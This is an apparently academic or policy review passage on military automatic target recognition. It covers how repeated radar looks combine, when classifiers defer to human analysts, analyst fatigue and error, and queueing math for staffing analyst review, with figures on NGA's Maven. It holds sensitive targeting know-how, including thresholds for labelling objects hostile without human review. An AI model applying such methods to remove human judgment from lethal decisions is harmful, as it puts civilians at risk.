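Koch and colleagues correct for this by measuring how often one result follows another, separately for targets and non-targets. In the middle row, a "hostile" result is followed by another 11 times in 12 for a hostile vehicle and 7 times in 12 for a harmless one. The second result should therefore multiply the product by 11/7, or about 1.6, instead of 5. The system then needs eight "hostile" results in a row to reach 95, instead of three.

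When dependence lasts longer than one look, Koch and colleagues adjust the test by the effective number of independent observations. A standard formula for this number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of looks and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten looks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent looks, and adding more looks at that correlation never raises the effective number above two.

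Taking the second look from a different angle helps. According to Ressler and colleagues, the radar reflections from a vehicle-sized object no longer resemble the earlier ones once the angle has changed by about 0.3°, at the radar frequency they used. An aircraft flying across the line of sight at a distance of 10 km covers that angle in about 50 m. However, such a small change removes only errors caused by the fine pattern of reflections. It will not help with a tank carrying fuel drums that its template lacks, or with a vehicle missing from the library.

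In *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System* (Thompson, 2006), the recogniser's library held four vehicle types, including the BTR-70 personnel carrier, and the tests added two vehicles from outside it. In side views, the recogniser labelled 96% of the images of those two vehicles "BTR-70" at long range and 91% at closer range, so a second look from the side would nearly always repeat the mistake. Thompson's fusion method took these error rates into account and gave little weight to a "BTR-70" label, whose reliability stayed at or below 70% even after four looks. Without tests on such vehicles, the method would have had no basis for discounting the label.

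Thompson simulated two aircraft that each took one look from far away and one from closer in, and combined the four looks as if they were independent. Performance with measured radar images was nearly 10% lower than in a purely simulated version. Thompson attributes this mainly to the simplified model of the recogniser, which ignored how errors cluster at certain angles. The experiment could not show much about how errors correlate between looks, because the long-range and close-range images came from different data collections and sometimes showed different vehicles of the same type. Errors would probably be more correlated across four looks at the same vehicle.

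In the measured results, combining four looks, some good and some poor, made the labels more reliable, but the system correctly identified a smaller share of the vehicles than it did from a single close-range look.

*Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) studied correlation by combining radar sensors at four levels of correlation, using both simple logical rules and a neural network. The results suggested that reducing the correlation, both within each sensor and between sensors, may improve performance. Performance also changed with the number of looks the system was forced to take, the base rates, the highest permitted rejection rate and the acceptable error rates. The number of looks therefore has to be set together with the other limits, as in the framework later published in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations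 and sensor fusion* (Laine and Bauer, 2008).

Correlation can sometimes help. Mindrup (2005), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, combined two classifiers on artificial data with correlations from 0 to 0.9. In one problem, stronger correlation between the measurements made the classes easier to separate, and the lowest-cost rule changed from requiring both classifiers to choose "hostile" to accepting a "hostile" from either. In another, the cost assigned to a non-declaration affected the total cost five to ten times as much as any other factor, including correlation. A programme should therefore measure the effect of correlation on its own sensors instead of assuming that it is absent or always harmful.

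### Choosing which look to take

Unlike Wald's test, a value-of-information rule can choose between sensors and give some looks a larger penalty than others. The value of a look is the expected loss of the best decision now minus the expected loss of the best decision after the look. The system subtracts each look's penalty from its value and takes the look with the largest result, or none if every result is negative.

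In this example, an object has a 0.70 probability of being hostile. The costs are the same as earlier: 100 for a false hostile label, 20 for a missed threat, and 1 for a deferral plus 1 for each minute of waiting. An ordinary look is right five times in six, and a fine-mode look is right 50 times in 51.

| Wait for an analyst (minutes) | Cheapest choice now | Its cost | Value of an ordinary look | Value of a fine-mode look |
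|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defer | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Defer | 5 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 9 | Defer | 10 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| 14 | Label non-hostile | 14 | 6.7 | 13.1 |

A look has value only if some possible result would change the decision. When an analyst is free, the ordinary look has no value, because it would move the probability to either 0.92 or 0.32 and the system would defer the object in both cases. As the queue grows, the same look becomes worth taking.

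Judging looks one at a time can be misleading. With a four-minute wait, one ordinary look is worth nothing, but two are worth about 2.4 because two matching results would justify a label. A system that considers only the next look would therefore never take the first one. Planning several looks ahead avoids this, but the number of combinations to compare grows quickly with each extra look and sensor.

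The rule also depends on knowing how accurate each look will be. If the library has no images of one candidate type from the angle of the second look, the system may be wrong with high confidence, as Shaya's radar experiments showed. It is safer to choose an angle at which the library covers all the candidates.

### What another look costs

The simplest drawback of another look is the time it takes, but the system can keep looking while the object waits for an analyst. If the queue is nine minutes long and each look takes one minute, the system can send the object to the analysts, keep looking, and remove it from the queue if the evidence crosses a threshold.

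A moving vehicle can also get mixed up with others between looks. A tracker has to establish that all the looks show the same vehicle before they can be combined. Ressler and colleagues list situations that make this difficult, such as a long gap while the aircraft turns round, several vehicles crossing at a junction, a blocked line of sight and heavy traffic. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* warns that sparse evidence can also make a system lose track of an object it has already identified.

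Tracking errors limit how much a second look can add, even with a perfect sensor. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the second look shows a neighbouring vehicle, and half the neighbours are hostile. The sensor will then return "hostile" 95% of the time if the original vehicle is hostile and 5% of the time if it is harmless. A "hostile" result multiplies the odds that the original vehicle is hostile by 19, well below the factor of 95 that Wald's test requires.

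Moving closer exposes the aircraft. Thompson notes that forces have traditionally confirmed targets by eye, which brings the aircraft near the suspected target, gives up the advantage of long-range weapons and limits how many targets it can deal with. The value-of-information rule can include this risk. If losing a drone is as bad as 5,000 deferrals, a pass that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it adds an expected loss of 5 deferrals. In the table, with a nine-minute queue, that loss outweighs the benefit of an ordinary look but not of a fine-mode look.

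Sensor time is limited too. Novak and colleagues expected the radar on the Global Hawk drone to cover 140,000 km² a day at 1.0 m resolution, or nearly 100 km² a minute, so each minute spent on a revisit leaves roughly that much ground unsearched. Sharpening the existing image by computer takes no extra sensor time, but in their tests it closed only part of the gap in accuracy between 1.0 m and 0.3 m images.

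### When a person adds something a sensor cannot

More looks can settle what type of vehicle an object is, but whether it is hostile also depends on who is using it and for what. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72 tanks. If an image of a T-72 is equally likely whichever side the tank belongs to, it doesn't change the odds that the tank is hostile, and neither would a hundred more such images. A radio transponder or a recognition marking could settle the question, and so could an officer who knows which unit is on that road.

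The same applies to a pickup truck that could belong to a farmer or to a group of fighters. Knowledge of civilian patterns of life, meaning what people in an area normally do and when, may explain why twelve trucks gather at a crossroads every Thursday. Someone who knows about the weekly market can recognise it even in a poor image, but a sharper image alone would not show why the trucks are there. A camera that watched the crossroads for a month could record the pattern, but reconnaissance flights rarely have that much time, and someone would still have to judge whether this Thursday's gathering is the usual one.

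If an analyst has only the classifier's image, their opinion is close to another look from the same angle, and a branch across the turret may mislead both analyst and classifier. A programme that defers objects for context has to give the analyst that context, such as earlier footage, reports from ground units and the location of nearby schools and hospitals. If the only doubt is whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels, a fine-mode revisit will often resolve it sooner and leave the analyst free for objects whose status no image can show.

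## Learning which cases to send to which analyst

A threshold on the classifier's confidence sends an analyst the objects on which the classifier has low confidence, whether or not the analyst is any better at identifying them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this flaw with a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The program often misses a form of melanoma that lacks pigment, so it passes possible cases of that form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the program should give its own answer despite its low confidence. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, it should pass on more cases than its confidence alone would suggest.

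Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the errors of both the model and the person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a test on wildlife photographs in which people had mislabelled about 16,000 of 150,000 images, mostly ones that contained animals. The trained rule therefore sent people mainly empty images. It deferred only 1% of the photographs, which cut the review work from about 302 hours a month to three at most.

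### When the analyst is more likely to be right

For a given image, let *m* be the chance that the classifier's best label is right and *a* the chance that the analyst would be right. The system should defer when *a* is greater than *m*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors overall. If each deferral is counted as a fraction *k* of an error, the system should defer when *a* − *k* is greater than *m*.

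Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's rule is the special case in which the analyst is equally reliable on every object. Setting a fixed threshold of 0.7 amounts to assuming that a − k equals 0.7 for every image. The invented objects below, with k set to zero, show what can go wrong.

| Object | Classifier's chance of being right | Analyst's chance of being right | Threshold of 0.7 | Learning to defer |
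|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank under netting, too faint for the analyst's screen | 0.60 | 0.45 | Defer | Label |
| Launcher that resembles a truck | 0.85 | 0.97 | Label | Defer |
| Half-hidden personnel carrier | 0.55 | 0.80 | Defer | Defer |

The threshold leads to 0.90 errors on average over the three objects, and the learned rule to 0.63.

### What an analyst's mistakes do to the thresholds

With the earlier costs of 100 for a false hostile label, 20 for a missed threat and 1 for a deferral, the system deferred when the probability p that the object is hostile was between 0.05 and 0.99. Those thresholds assume that the analyst never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the analyst condemns 5% of harmless objects and clears 5% of hostile ones. The expected cost of deferral is then

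1 + p × 0.05 × 20 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 100 = 6 − 4p.

The non-hostile label has an expected loss of 20p, which is less than 6 − 4p when p is below 0.25. The hostile label has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 6 − 4p when p is above about 0.98. The same calculation gives the thresholds for other error rates.

| Analyst's error rate | Non-hostile below | Hostile above |
|---|---|---|
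| 0% | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 47% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one because most objects near it are harmless, and the analyst error with the highest cost is labeling a harmless object hostile. For an object with a 10% chance of being hostile, the non-hostile label has an expected cost of 2. Deferral has an expected cost of 5.6, of which 4.5 comes from the risk that the analyst will wrongly label the object hostile. The system therefore labels the object non-hostile without consulting the analyst, although one such object in ten is a threat. An officer who finds that unacceptable has to revise the costs or find a more accurate analyst.

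The deferral band depends as much on which mistakes an analyst makes as on how many. If an analyst labels 1% of harmless objects hostile and 9% of hostile objects harmless, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.97. Swapping the two rates changes it to 0.35 to 0.99, so testers have to measure them separately. The calculation also assumes that the analyst's error rates don't change with p, but an analyst who knows that nine in ten such objects are harmless may well demand stronger evidence before labelling one hostile.

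### Training the rule

For each training image, developers need the confirmed true label and the analyst's answer. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) notes that they do not need a record of what else the analyst knew.

Madras and colleagues train a network to label an image and to decide whether to pass it to an analyst. The loss on each image is the classifier's loss if the network keeps the case and the analyst's loss if it passes. Mozannar and Sontag prove that training with a multi-class version of this loss does not always lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. In one of their tests, the network learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images kept shrinking towards zero while the analyst's stayed the same.

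Their alternative treats "defer" as one more label. The network produces a share Q for each vehicle type and for deferral, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on an image is

−log Q(true type) − [1 if the analyst was right, otherwise 0] × log Q(defer).

Each image pulls the network towards the true type, and also towards deferral if the analyst got that image right. Over many similar images, the pull towards each type is proportional to that type's probability, and the pull towards deferral is proportional to a. These add up to 1 + a, so the best possible network gives each type a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + a, and gives deferral a/(1 + a). Suppose an image has a 0.6 probability of showing a tank and 0.4 of showing a truck, and the analyst is right about 80% of such images, so a is 0.8. The shares are then 0.33 for a tank, 0.22 for a truck and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral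 has the largest share exactly when a is greater than the probability of the most likely type, which is the rule derived above.

A simpler approach trains one network to label objects and another to predict when the analyst is right, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag found that their single network did better when data were scarce. They used 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who recognised five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. The system with one network was right on 70% of images, compared with 62% for the system with two.

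They also tested a case with true labels for 55,000 photographs but human answers for only 5,000 of them, so they trained a second network to predict where people err and used it to fill in the missing answers. The combined system was right on 96.3% of images while sending about half of them to the person, compared with 95.2% for the person alone and 95.1% for the separate networks.

Joint training puts less pressure on a classifier to learn the cases it leaves to people. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a system will do worst on those cases if the people become unavailable. A reconnaissance drone can lose its radio link to the analysts at any time, so its classifier should learn to label every type of object as well as it can, even if joint training would score higher while the link works.

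Verma and Nalisnick found in 2022 that the "defer" label can give poor estimates of the analyst's accuracy. The network can give deferral a share of 0.6, which would imply that the analyst is right 150% of the time. The comparison between analyst and machine may still come out correctly, but a programme that uses the analyst's accuracy in a cost calculation needs a usable number.

Testers also have to measure the combined system, because it can perform badly even when its parts perform well. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for abusive tweets with a simulated reviewer. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, while the reviewer's was only 3 points higher. When the system compared confidence scores to decide when to defer, the gap rose to 45 points. A target recognition system could similarly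 mislabel one group's vehicles as hostile more often than either the classifier or the analyst would alone.

### Choosing among several analysts

When several analysts are available, the system compares the classifier with the analyst most likely to be right about the image. One analyst may know radar images well and another may know the local vehicles. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers, starting in 2023, extended the training losses from one expert to several.

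In theory, an extra analyst can never make the best rule worse, but a rule trained with the extended losses can get worse in practice. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a large photograph collection and added simulated dog experts one at a time. Each expert was right on 85% of images of five dog species and 75% of images of other dogs, and was no better than chance on everything else. As they added experts, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

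The cause is the division that made the single-analyst loss work. With five analysts who are each right 80% of the time, the network divides every share by 5 instead of 1.8. The shares for tank and truck fall to 0.12 and 0.08, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04 and becomes harder to learn. Liu and colleagues propose a loss that counts only one analyst for each training image, the one the network scores highest among those who got it right. This improved accuracy in their tests.

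A rule that always picks the best analyst would send nearly everything to the most experienced person. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each person can take only a fixed share of the work, the best rule subtracts each person's "shadow price" from their chance of being right and picks the person with the highest result. Suppose a senior analyst has a 0.95 chance of being right on one object and 0.90 on another, a junior has 0.90 and 0.60, and each can take only one. With a shadow price of 0.10 for the senior and zero for the junior, the first object goes to the junior (0.90 against 0.85) and the second to the senior (0.80 against 0.60). Together they get an average of 1.80 objects right, compared with 1.55 if the senior takes the first object.

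One system learns each person's skills while it works, and raises the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has received more than their share. It made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares in every test, including one that paired a human annotator with a neural network on noisy photographs. However, the combination did not always beat its better member working alone. The method also assumes that the system learns the true label immediately after each answer.

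Alves and colleagues also allow some errors to cost more than others. One model estimates the probability of each class, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize total cost while keeping each analyst within their limit for that day. Training needs an answer from only one analyst per case, whereas many methods need every analyst to label every case. In simulated bank-fraud reviews with nine artificial analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

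### Analysts whose accuracy changes

The rules so far treat an analyst's accuracy on a given image as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that also counts how many cases the person has handled in the session. Its simulated person improves briefly with practice and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Each deferral tires the person a little, so a deferral now can make a later one less reliable. FALCON therefore learns its rule by trial and error over whole sessions of 100 or 200 images, with upper and lower limits on the number deferred.

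The table gives results on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The classifier alone classifies 65% of them correctly. The scores are average accuracy over all levels of coverage. None of the methods had trained on the particular fatigue curve used in the test.

| Simulated person's accuracy | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Peaks after about 40 images, then declines gradually | 76.2 | 71.6 |
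| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When the person stayed accurate throughout, sharing the work with the classifier was no better than leaving it all to one of them. FALCON also outperformed the methods it was compared with when the simulated person followed a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But no real person took part in the tests. In the simulation, errors fall on images at random and every case is equally tiring, but a blurred radar image probably takes more effort than a clear one.

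In the cost example, if fatigue raises an analyst's error rate from 5% to 20% during a shift, the thresholds move from 0.25 and 0.98 to 0.58 and 0.94. A system that accounts for fatigue would label more objects hostile without human review as the analyst tires. Bringing in a fresh analyst avoids this, but a system that can choose only between the classifier and one tired analyst does not have that option.

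FALCON assumes a general shape for the decline in a person's accuracy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead give the routing network a record of whether the person's recent answers were right. They simulated sessions of 50 images using accuracy curves from three real annotators of small photographs. Accuracy for the three was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% under a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

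Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the pattern, for instance in a sudden lapse. The system receives feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired analyst, it has no way to detect that the analyst has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

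The routing rule can change how well people perform. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three standard deferral methods send people a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes. On chest X-rays where a collapsed lung appeared in 3% of training images, the methods deferred about 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. Participants identified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones. After a long run of identical answers, participants were more likely to switch to a wrong one, seemingly because they expected a more even mix. An analyst whose queue holds mostly launchers might likewise doubt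 correct answers. The researchers suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed.

### Deferral under military conditions

The open literature appears to contain no military trial of learning to defer. The experiments above used photographs, X-rays, tweets, galaxy images and fraud alerts, often with simulated people. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020) describes a loosely related exercise in which four analysts and a machine located a ship with and without its tracking signal. The exercise compared how certain they were but did not test which cases each should handle.

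A target recognition programme would have trouble collecting the training data. Measuring a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 objects of confirmed identity, so testing five analysts in four combinations of sensor and lighting takes more than 9,000 answers. If an analyst being tested also supplied the correct answers for the trial, that analyst will appear to be right every time, and the trained rule will defer far too much.

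Learning during operations would avoid a large data collection effort, but an object's identity may be confirmed weeks later or never. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns from delayed human feedback on only the cases it defers, while the people it defers to have limited time. In military use, the gaps in feedback would probably be worse, since people are more likely to check objects that someone struck or followed than those that everyone ignored.

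Crews also change, and a rule trained on one team's answers is of little use for predicting how a replacement will perform. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning as the available experts change. A simpler option is to estimate accuracy by training level and sensor instead of by individual, and to give each newcomer a short test on objects whose identity is known. This loses some detail, but a unit that rotates every few months may never collect enough answers to model each person.

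This rule fails on unfamiliar objects, as a confidence threshold does. The system won't send the bus that scored 0.99 for "tank" to an analyst unless it estimates that the analyst's accuracy is above 0.99. That estimate doesn't help, because it too comes from images of vehicles in the library. Wu and colleagues tested their method on data that differed from the training data, such as scans from another hospital, but not on new types of object. The novelty test therefore has to run before the routing rule and send unfamiliar objects to an analyst regardless of the classifier's score.

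Deferral helps least when the analyst sees only the image that the classifier saw. If the true probability given the image is 0.6 for "tank" and 0.4 for "truck", an analyst with no other information can be right at most 60% of the time, and so can an ideal classifier. Deferral can then reduce errors only where the real classifier falls short of the ideal one. Madras and colleagues assume instead that the person has information the model lacks. An analyst who can radio a ground unit has such information, but developers must record training answers from analysts with the same radio access. Answers collected at a desk with only the images would make the analyst look less accurate than in the field, and the trained rule would leave the classifier with cases that the analyst could have resolved.

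## Sizing the analyst queue

Every object that a system defers becomes work for an analyst, so coverage helps determine how many analysts are needed. Suppose a system processes 1,000 objects an hour and sends every case it defers to one analyst, who clears 30 an hour on average. At 98% coverage, 20 cases arrive each hour and the analyst is busy two thirds of the time. At 97%, 30 arrive and the analyst has no spare time. Coverage here is measured after any second looks, since a case that another look settles needs no analyst.

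### How the backlog grows

In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long. If λ cases arrive each hour and the analyst can clear μ per hour, the mean time from a case's arrival to the analyst's answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. With 20 arrivals an hour and an analyst who can clear 30, the mean is 6 minutes, of which 4 are waiting and 2 are review.

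| Coverage | Cases an hour | Analyst's time in use | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.7% |
| 98% | 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 97.5% | 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 97.2% | 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 97% | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

If cases came exactly two minutes apart and each took exactly two minutes, one analyst could handle 30 an hour indefinitely. When cases arrive at random, the analyst is sometimes idle and can't save that time for a later rush. At 97% coverage the average backlog is therefore about 17 cases after an eight-hour shift and about 30 after a full day. At 96% the backlog grows by 10 cases every hour.

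In the earlier cost example, each minute of waiting added 1 to the cost of deferral, and deferral was no longer worthwhile once that cost reached 16.7. At 97.2% coverage the average wait is 28 minutes, so by that measure the system would do better to label everything itself.

The model is simplified. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waiting time would halve, and the answer at 98% coverage would take 4 minutes instead of 6. The model also omits work that would make the real queue longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which an error that escapes review may return to the same people as extra work. If one answer in ten came back, 28 new cases an hour would become about 31 reviews, which is more than the analyst can do. Analysts may also have to check labels that the system did give, as they do with Maven. If the analyst must confirm 20 "hostile" labels an hour, the load at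 98% coverage rises from 20 cases an hour to 40.

### Bursts, shift changes and several analysts

Withheld cases tend to come in clusters, because whatever confuses the classifier about one vehicle usually confuses it about the next. If a convoy adds 30 cases at once to the queue at 98% coverage, the last of them waits about an hour. Since 20 new cases arrive each hour and the analyst clears 30, the backlog shrinks by 10 an hour and takes three hours to disappear. A half-hour shift change with nobody at the screen leaves 10 cases, which take an hour to clear. Overlapping the shifts prevents this backlog.

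A small change in the targets can have the same effect for days. In tests by Novak and colleagues, the classifier returned "unknown" for 4 of 251 images of one T72 tank, but for 39 of 255 images of another that had fuel drums. At 1,000 images an hour, those rates would send analysts 16 and 153 cases an hour. One analyst could handle 16, but 153 would need at least six.

Analysts who share one queue answer cases faster on average than the same number with separate queues. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, gives the standard formula for c operators: the mean wait before review is P/(cμ − λ), where P is the probability that an arriving case finds every operator busy. With 40 cases an hour, two analysts on a shared queue answer in 3.6 minutes on average. If each has a separate queue with 20 cases an hour, the average is 6 minutes, because one may sit idle while the other has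 a backlog. A rule that sends each case to the analyst most likely to get it right loses some of this benefit.

The next table applies the formula to 1,000 objects an hour.

| Coverage | Cases an hour | Fewest analysts who can keep up | Mean time to an answer | Analysts needed for a mean of 5 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 1 | 6.0 minutes | 2 |
| 95% | 50 | 2 | 6.5 minutes | 3 |
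| 90% | 100 | 4 | 4.0 minutes | 4 |
| 80% | 200 | 7 | 7.2 minutes | 8 |

These are the numbers of analysts at their screens at any one time. Keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours, or about five people working 35 hours each, so the eight seats in the last row need nearly 40 people before allowing for leave and training. The arithmetic also assumes that analysts work as fast and as accurately at the end of a shift as at the start, which may not be true.

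### Priority and expiry

Taking cases in order of arrival gives a vehicle next to friendly troops the same priority as one in an empty valley. Suppose a quarter of the cases are urgent, and a single analyst always takes urgent cases first but never interrupts a review to do so.

| Coverage | Mean time without priorities | Urgent cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
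| 97.2% | 30 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| 96% | Grows without limit | 5 minutes | Grows without limit |

Prioritizing urgent cases protects them even when the queue as a whole is overloaded, but it does not add capacity. At 96% coverage, 30 ordinary cases arrive each hour and the analyst has time for 20, so a third of them are never reviewed.

The queue also needs a priority rule, such as ranking cases by how much a review can reduce the expected cost. With the earlier costs, the best label has an expected cost of 14 for an object with a 0.70 probability of being hostile and 2 for an object at 0.98. If both reviews take two minutes, the analyst should take the 0.70 object first. Unfamiliar objects need a separate rule because their scores mean little.

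A case also loses value as it ages. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can be 10 km away after 15 minutes, so confirming that it was a launcher no longer shows where it is. An expiry rule removes such cases so that analysts don't spend time on them. The clock should start when the sensor takes the image, because a case may already be several minutes old when it joins the queue.

The best review order changes when cases can expire. Suppose cases expire after 15 minutes in the queue, and 40 arrive each hour for one analyst. About 10 an hour will expire whatever the order. If the analyst takes the oldest first, the cases reviewed will have waited about 10 minutes on average. If the analyst takes the newest first, more than half of them will have waited less than two minutes. Newest-first leaves older cases waiting, but getting an answer while it is still useful matters more than reviewing cases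 in order of arrival.

### The case that nobody reaches

The expiry rule determines what happens to an object when its case expires. In the model in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), a post that no reviewer reaches keeps the machine's decision. *SARC* instead requires the system to treat an action as refused if no operator can respond while the action is still reversible.

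Refusing an expired case works well for strike requests, because a strike requires positive identification and a late review loses only the opportunity. It works badly for warnings. If a convoy's display leaves out every object that an analyst has not confirmed, an expired case has the same effect as a "non-hostile" label. In the earlier example, that label has an expected loss of 18 for an object with a 0.90 probability of being hostile. Keeping the machine's best label would reduce the expected loss to 10, but it would show an unreviewed "hostile" label, wrong one time in ten, to people who may assume that an analyst has checked it.

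A third possibility is to leave the object on the display as "unknown, not reviewed". The convoy can then avoid it, and nobody has grounds to attack it. The system can also have the sensor take another look, or pass the case to analysts elsewhere who have time. Each option has drawbacks, and a strike cell and a convoy using the same software may choose differently.

Expired cases need their own count. At 96% coverage in the example, the system defers 40 objects an hour, but the analyst answers only 30, and the other 10 expire with neither a label nor a review. A tester who records only "labelled" and "deferred" would report that all 40 went to a human.

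### Staffing figures from 1997 to 2026

Novak and colleagues wrote in 1997 that in a typical conflict, seven image analysts and a supervisor took about thirty minutes to produce a target report listing missile launchers and vehicles. They wrote that with the semi-automated system Lincoln Laboratory was helping to build, two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes of receiving the data. This reduction from four hours of staff time to 15 minutes is best read as a design claim, since the experiments they describe tested the detection and classification software, not a team of analysts. The classifier's error rate at 1.0 m resolution was high enough that analysts working from those images would have had to review more than the "unknown" cases.

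Recently published figures cover output and users more often than crews and queues. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has over 15,000 staff at more than 200 sites, according to its deputy director in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (Markham, 2026). Automated tools do about 30% of its basic analytic work. Its object-detection program, NGA Maven, produces millions of detections for more than 30,000 active users and has cut the time to detect an object of interest by up to 80% in some cases. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) quotes the agency's then director on using AI to sift "millions" of "detectors" a day, which seems to mean "detections".

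As a rough calculation, each percentage point of withheld labels produces 10,000 cases for every million detections a day. At 30 cases an hour, that is 333 hours of work, or 42 analysts each working eight hours without a pause. The agency may well filter detections before anyone reviews them, and Markham's testimony includes neither the number of cases waiting nor the rate at which analysts clear them.

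Faster software can lengthen the analyst's queue. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. In the example at 98% coverage, 40% more objects would raise the analyst's load from 20 to 28 cases an hour and the mean time to an answer from 6 to 30 minutes. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, expects NGA's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the number of objects also tripled, coverage would have to rise from 98% to 99.3% to keep the same analyst at 20 cases an hour.

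Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports the director's statement that a targeting cell of 20 people at Fort Bragg, using Maven tools, had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Targeting cells do more than interpret images. The Army also wants units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no time between decisions.

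### Deferral rules that take account of the queue

Chow's rule, applied to one object at a time, does not account for the delay that each deferral causes for other cases. With 20 cases an hour and one analyst, an additional case waits 4 minutes and adds about 12 minutes to the combined wait of the others. With 28 cases an hour, it waits 28 minutes and adds 7 hours to their combined wait.

In the earlier example, deferring a case at 98% coverage has a cost of 5 if only that case's own wait is counted. Including the wait it adds for other cases raises the cost to 17, slightly more than the 16.7 that a deferral can save at best. A rule that minimised total cost would therefore send this analyst fewer than 20 cases an hour. At 15 an hour the full cost is 7, and deferral is worthwhile for objects whose probability of being hostile is between 0.35 and 0.93.

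Some methods, including those of Wu and colleagues and Alves and colleagues, handle scarce analysts by fixing their share of the work or setting a daily limit. A limit of 160 cases a day averages 20 an hour over an eight-hour shift, but all 160 could still arrive in the morning. Wu and colleagues also tried assigning tasks in batches of 100, which gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one at a time. At 1,000 objects an hour, a batch of that size takes 6 minutes to fill, so the average object would wait 3 minutes before the system assigned it.

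In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) make the deferral rule depend on the length of the queue. Their system defers a case when the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the reviewer's fee plus the future cost of making the queue one case longer. They prove that the deferral threshold should rise with the backlog, and that it should fall when the classifier becomes less reliable, provided that the immediate risk of errors outweighs the expected crowding.

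In one simulation of content moderation, ten cases arrived each minute, more than the five reviewers could handle, and the classifier occasionally became unreliable for a few minutes.

| Rule | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to the classifier's reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

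Nearly all of the saving came from monitoring the queue. Monitoring the classifier's reliability as well almost halved the remaining severe errors. However, the simulated reviewers never made mistakes, and the system always had accurate information about its classifier's reliability. A military system would have to estimate reliability from late and incomplete evidence.

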